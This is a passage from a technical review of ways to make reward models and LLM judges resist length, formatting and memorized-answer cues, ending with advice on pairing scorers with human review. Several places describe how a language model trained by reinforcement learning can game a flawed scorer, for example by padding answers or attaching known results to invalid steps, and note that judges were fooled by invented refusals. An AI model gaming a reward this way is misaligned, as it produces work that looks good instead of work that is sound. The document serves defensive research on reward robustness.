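Length and formatting now predict the winner much less well. The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with this reward model's preferences won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length. One trained with the ordinary reward model's preferences won 33.5%.

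The ties also discourage a reward model from favoring coherent answers regardless of the prompt. But the method does little to stop a scorer from relying on answer templates, because a scorer that recognizes the usual answers to a prompt already ranks them above borrowed ones. It doesn't teach verification either, because a wrong answer can still be on topic. To teach the difference between solutions A and C, the developer has to borrow answers from nearly identical prompts and check which ones are right.

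*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. A language model identifies qualities that matter for the prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Rewriting may also change an answer's length or tone, so the researchers also show the reward model the same two versions under an unrelated prompt and label them a tie. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 7.2 on reasoning and 13.2 on safety. The worse versions resemble the false steps in the audit, so this method could improve error detection as well as resistance to surface cues if the language model introduces real errors.

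### The sum-to-zero regularizer

Hong and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training makes the hidden states of different answers vary more and more in magnitude, which they blame for poor results on new data. They add a penalty to the loss for each batch B of training pairs:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ [(1 / 2|B|) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) + r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))]²

The expression in square brackets is the average of all the scores in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper describes the penalty as restraining individual extreme scores, but that doesn't follow from the formula. Scores of 50 and −50 average to zero, so they add no penalty. For random batches of independent pairs, the expected value of the squared average is:

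μ² + Var(m) / |B|

Here m is the average of a pair's two scores, and μ is the mean of m over all pairs. So the penalty mainly reduces differences in average score between prompts, while the gap between two answers to the same prompt can still grow.

The regularizer raised the accuracy of the four small reward models trained on UltraFeedback by between 0 and 1.2 points on new prompts with answers by new models. It had a larger effect on style. With the strongest penalty, an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy comparisons, where the right answer is more elaborate. The reward model had a weaker preference for elaborate answers but was no better at finding the right one. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 70%, and its accuracy on math fell from 62.1%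 to 60.1%.

That can still be worthwhile before reinforcement learning. With a milder penalty, the trained language model's answers shrank from an average of 2,180 characters to 1,337, and its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 9.0%.

### Causal decomposition

Lu and colleagues try to separate the part of an answer that reflects the prompt from the part that doesn't. Their network predicts the prompt's representation from the answer, and s(x, y) is the squared error of the prediction. A small s means that the answer reveals what the user asked. They add it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

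loss = −log σ([r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] + k [s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)])

To fit the same preferences, the reward model has to learn roughly its ordinary score minus k × s(x, y). It therefore gives more credit to answers that stay on the subject.

A 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, while the borrowed-answer method reached 85.9% on the same data. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the borrowed-answer method did better (75.5% against 74.5%). The larger model also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifts off topic 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

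This repair addresses relevance and surface cues but not correctness. On its own, s picked the answer that people preferred only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Solution B to the shirt problem reveals the prompt as clearly as solution A does. Lu and colleagues warn that their method may reward answers that are on topic but false, and that it may do worse on safety because a refusal can look off topic.

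### Editing the scoring layer

In Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, the repair changes only the final layer of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state. The researchers first find a direction C in the hidden states that goes with a particular cue, such as length, confidence or flattery. They then remove some of that direction from the weights w:

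w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

Suppose w is (3, 2) and padding an answer shifts its hidden state by C = (1, 1). Padding then raises the score by 3 + 2 = 5. With λ = 1, the new weights are (3, 2) − 2.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), and the same padding no longer changes the score.

The method chooses λ separately for each cue, so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, it selects the cues that affect the scores most, without needing labels for which answers are better. Earlier editing methods corrected one bias chosen in advance.

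The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of bias.

| Test | Original | Further training with borrowed answers | Edited scoring layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, raised average accuracy only to about chance. The edit removed much of a misleading preference, but on average the reward models still couldn't tell which answer was better. RM-Bench's hard comparisons also don't test whether accuracy fell when the right answer was the more elaborate one, as it did with the sum-to-zero regularizer. In reinforcement learning, the edited reward model led to shorter answers (285 words instead of 331 for one language model), which Claude Sonnet 5 judged to be similar or slightly better in quality.

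An edit like this could help with the padding problem in the audit, but it wouldn't remove the recalled answers.

### Adversarial training on false steps

A process reward model trained on a fixed set of errors may miss other kinds. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a second model, the generator, to produce new errors by rewriting correct steps. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the process reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The process reward model gets 1 for judging a step correctly and −1 for judging it incorrectly. As the process reward model improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors to get them accepted.

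Half of the steps used to train the process reward model are correct steps from reference solutions. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect older kinds of errors.

The researchers used the process reward model to guide other language models through math problems, and report accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the strongest competing process reward model. This figure may be too high. For one language model, Gemma-3-27B, the paper lists an average lead of 12.6 points over the ReST-MCTS method, but the lead on any of the five benchmarks is at most 6.4 points. A simple average of the five benchmark scores for four language models gives a lead of about 2.3 points over ReST-MCTS.

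The gains came on problems unlike the training data, so the method may help a developer whose scorer misses errors on new prompts. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the method did no better than ReST-MCTS.

The labels may be a weakness, though, because a program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The program could mark a valid but unusual step as an error, and the process reward model would then learn an answer template. Juneja and colleagues train on the MATH dataset, where many problems have several valid solutions. Developers who use this method should include correct solutions by unusual routes in the next audit.

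### Retraining on fresh answers

A scorer can also become less accurate because newer models write different answers. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on answers from stronger, mostly newer models did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on such answers than judges trained on answers from weaker models.

The developer may not need to train a new judge. When the researchers continued training the old judges on the newer answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained on those answers from scratch. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, was still 3.3 points behind. The researchers tested this only with direct preference optimization on the math problems.

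New answers to the same prompts don't fix a reliance on templates or recalled answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers still lost up to 10.2 points on unseen problems. A developer who is already paying for new labels should collect some of them on new prompts.

### Deciding where to use a scorer

A prompt-specific scorer is acceptable when the prompts are fixed and known, and nobody is training a model against it. It could grade this year's exam or choose among answers to a company's 200 standard support questions. In these cases, training the scorer on the prompts it will grade helps, as it did for nearly all of Singh and colleagues' judges and for e-rater on the GRE argument task.

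The scorer then needs retraining whenever a right answer changes. If the company extends its refund period from 14 days to 30, a scorer that has memorized the old answer will reject the new one. If only the final result matters, an answer key takes fewer resources and is easier to check.

A prompt-specific scorer isn't suitable for open-ended chat, filtering data from new sources or reinforcement learning on new prompts. Even reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts is risky, because the language model can learn to attach known results to invalid steps. A scorer used for reinforcement learning should show only a small effect of exposure and catch errors in long, well-formatted answers to new prompts. In a trial run, quality should rise along with the score.

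ETS had people settle large disagreements between e-rater and a human grader. It allowed less disagreement on the TOEFL task where content mattered more, and a developer could allow less on mathematical reasoning than on writing style. ETS also sent unusual essays directly to human graders, and a developer can do the same with answers that are very long, nearly empty or addressed to the judge.

A second automated scorer costs less than a human, but only helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that two scorers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, and people review every disagreement:

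| | Disagreements | Both wrong, so nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18% | 1% |
| Errors that often coincide | 10% | 5% |

The scorers whose errors coincide disagree less often, so they look more reliable and need less human review, but five times as many mistakes go unnoticed. LLM judges can share weaknesses. For example, the invented refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. People should therefore also grade a random sample of the answers on which the scorers agree. A sample of 200 should contain about 2 mistakes if the scorers' errors are independent and about 11 if they often coincide.

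Reinforcement learning produces far too many answers for people to review every disagreement. The developer can have people grade a sample at regular intervals instead, and stop training if their grades fall while the scorer's keep rising.
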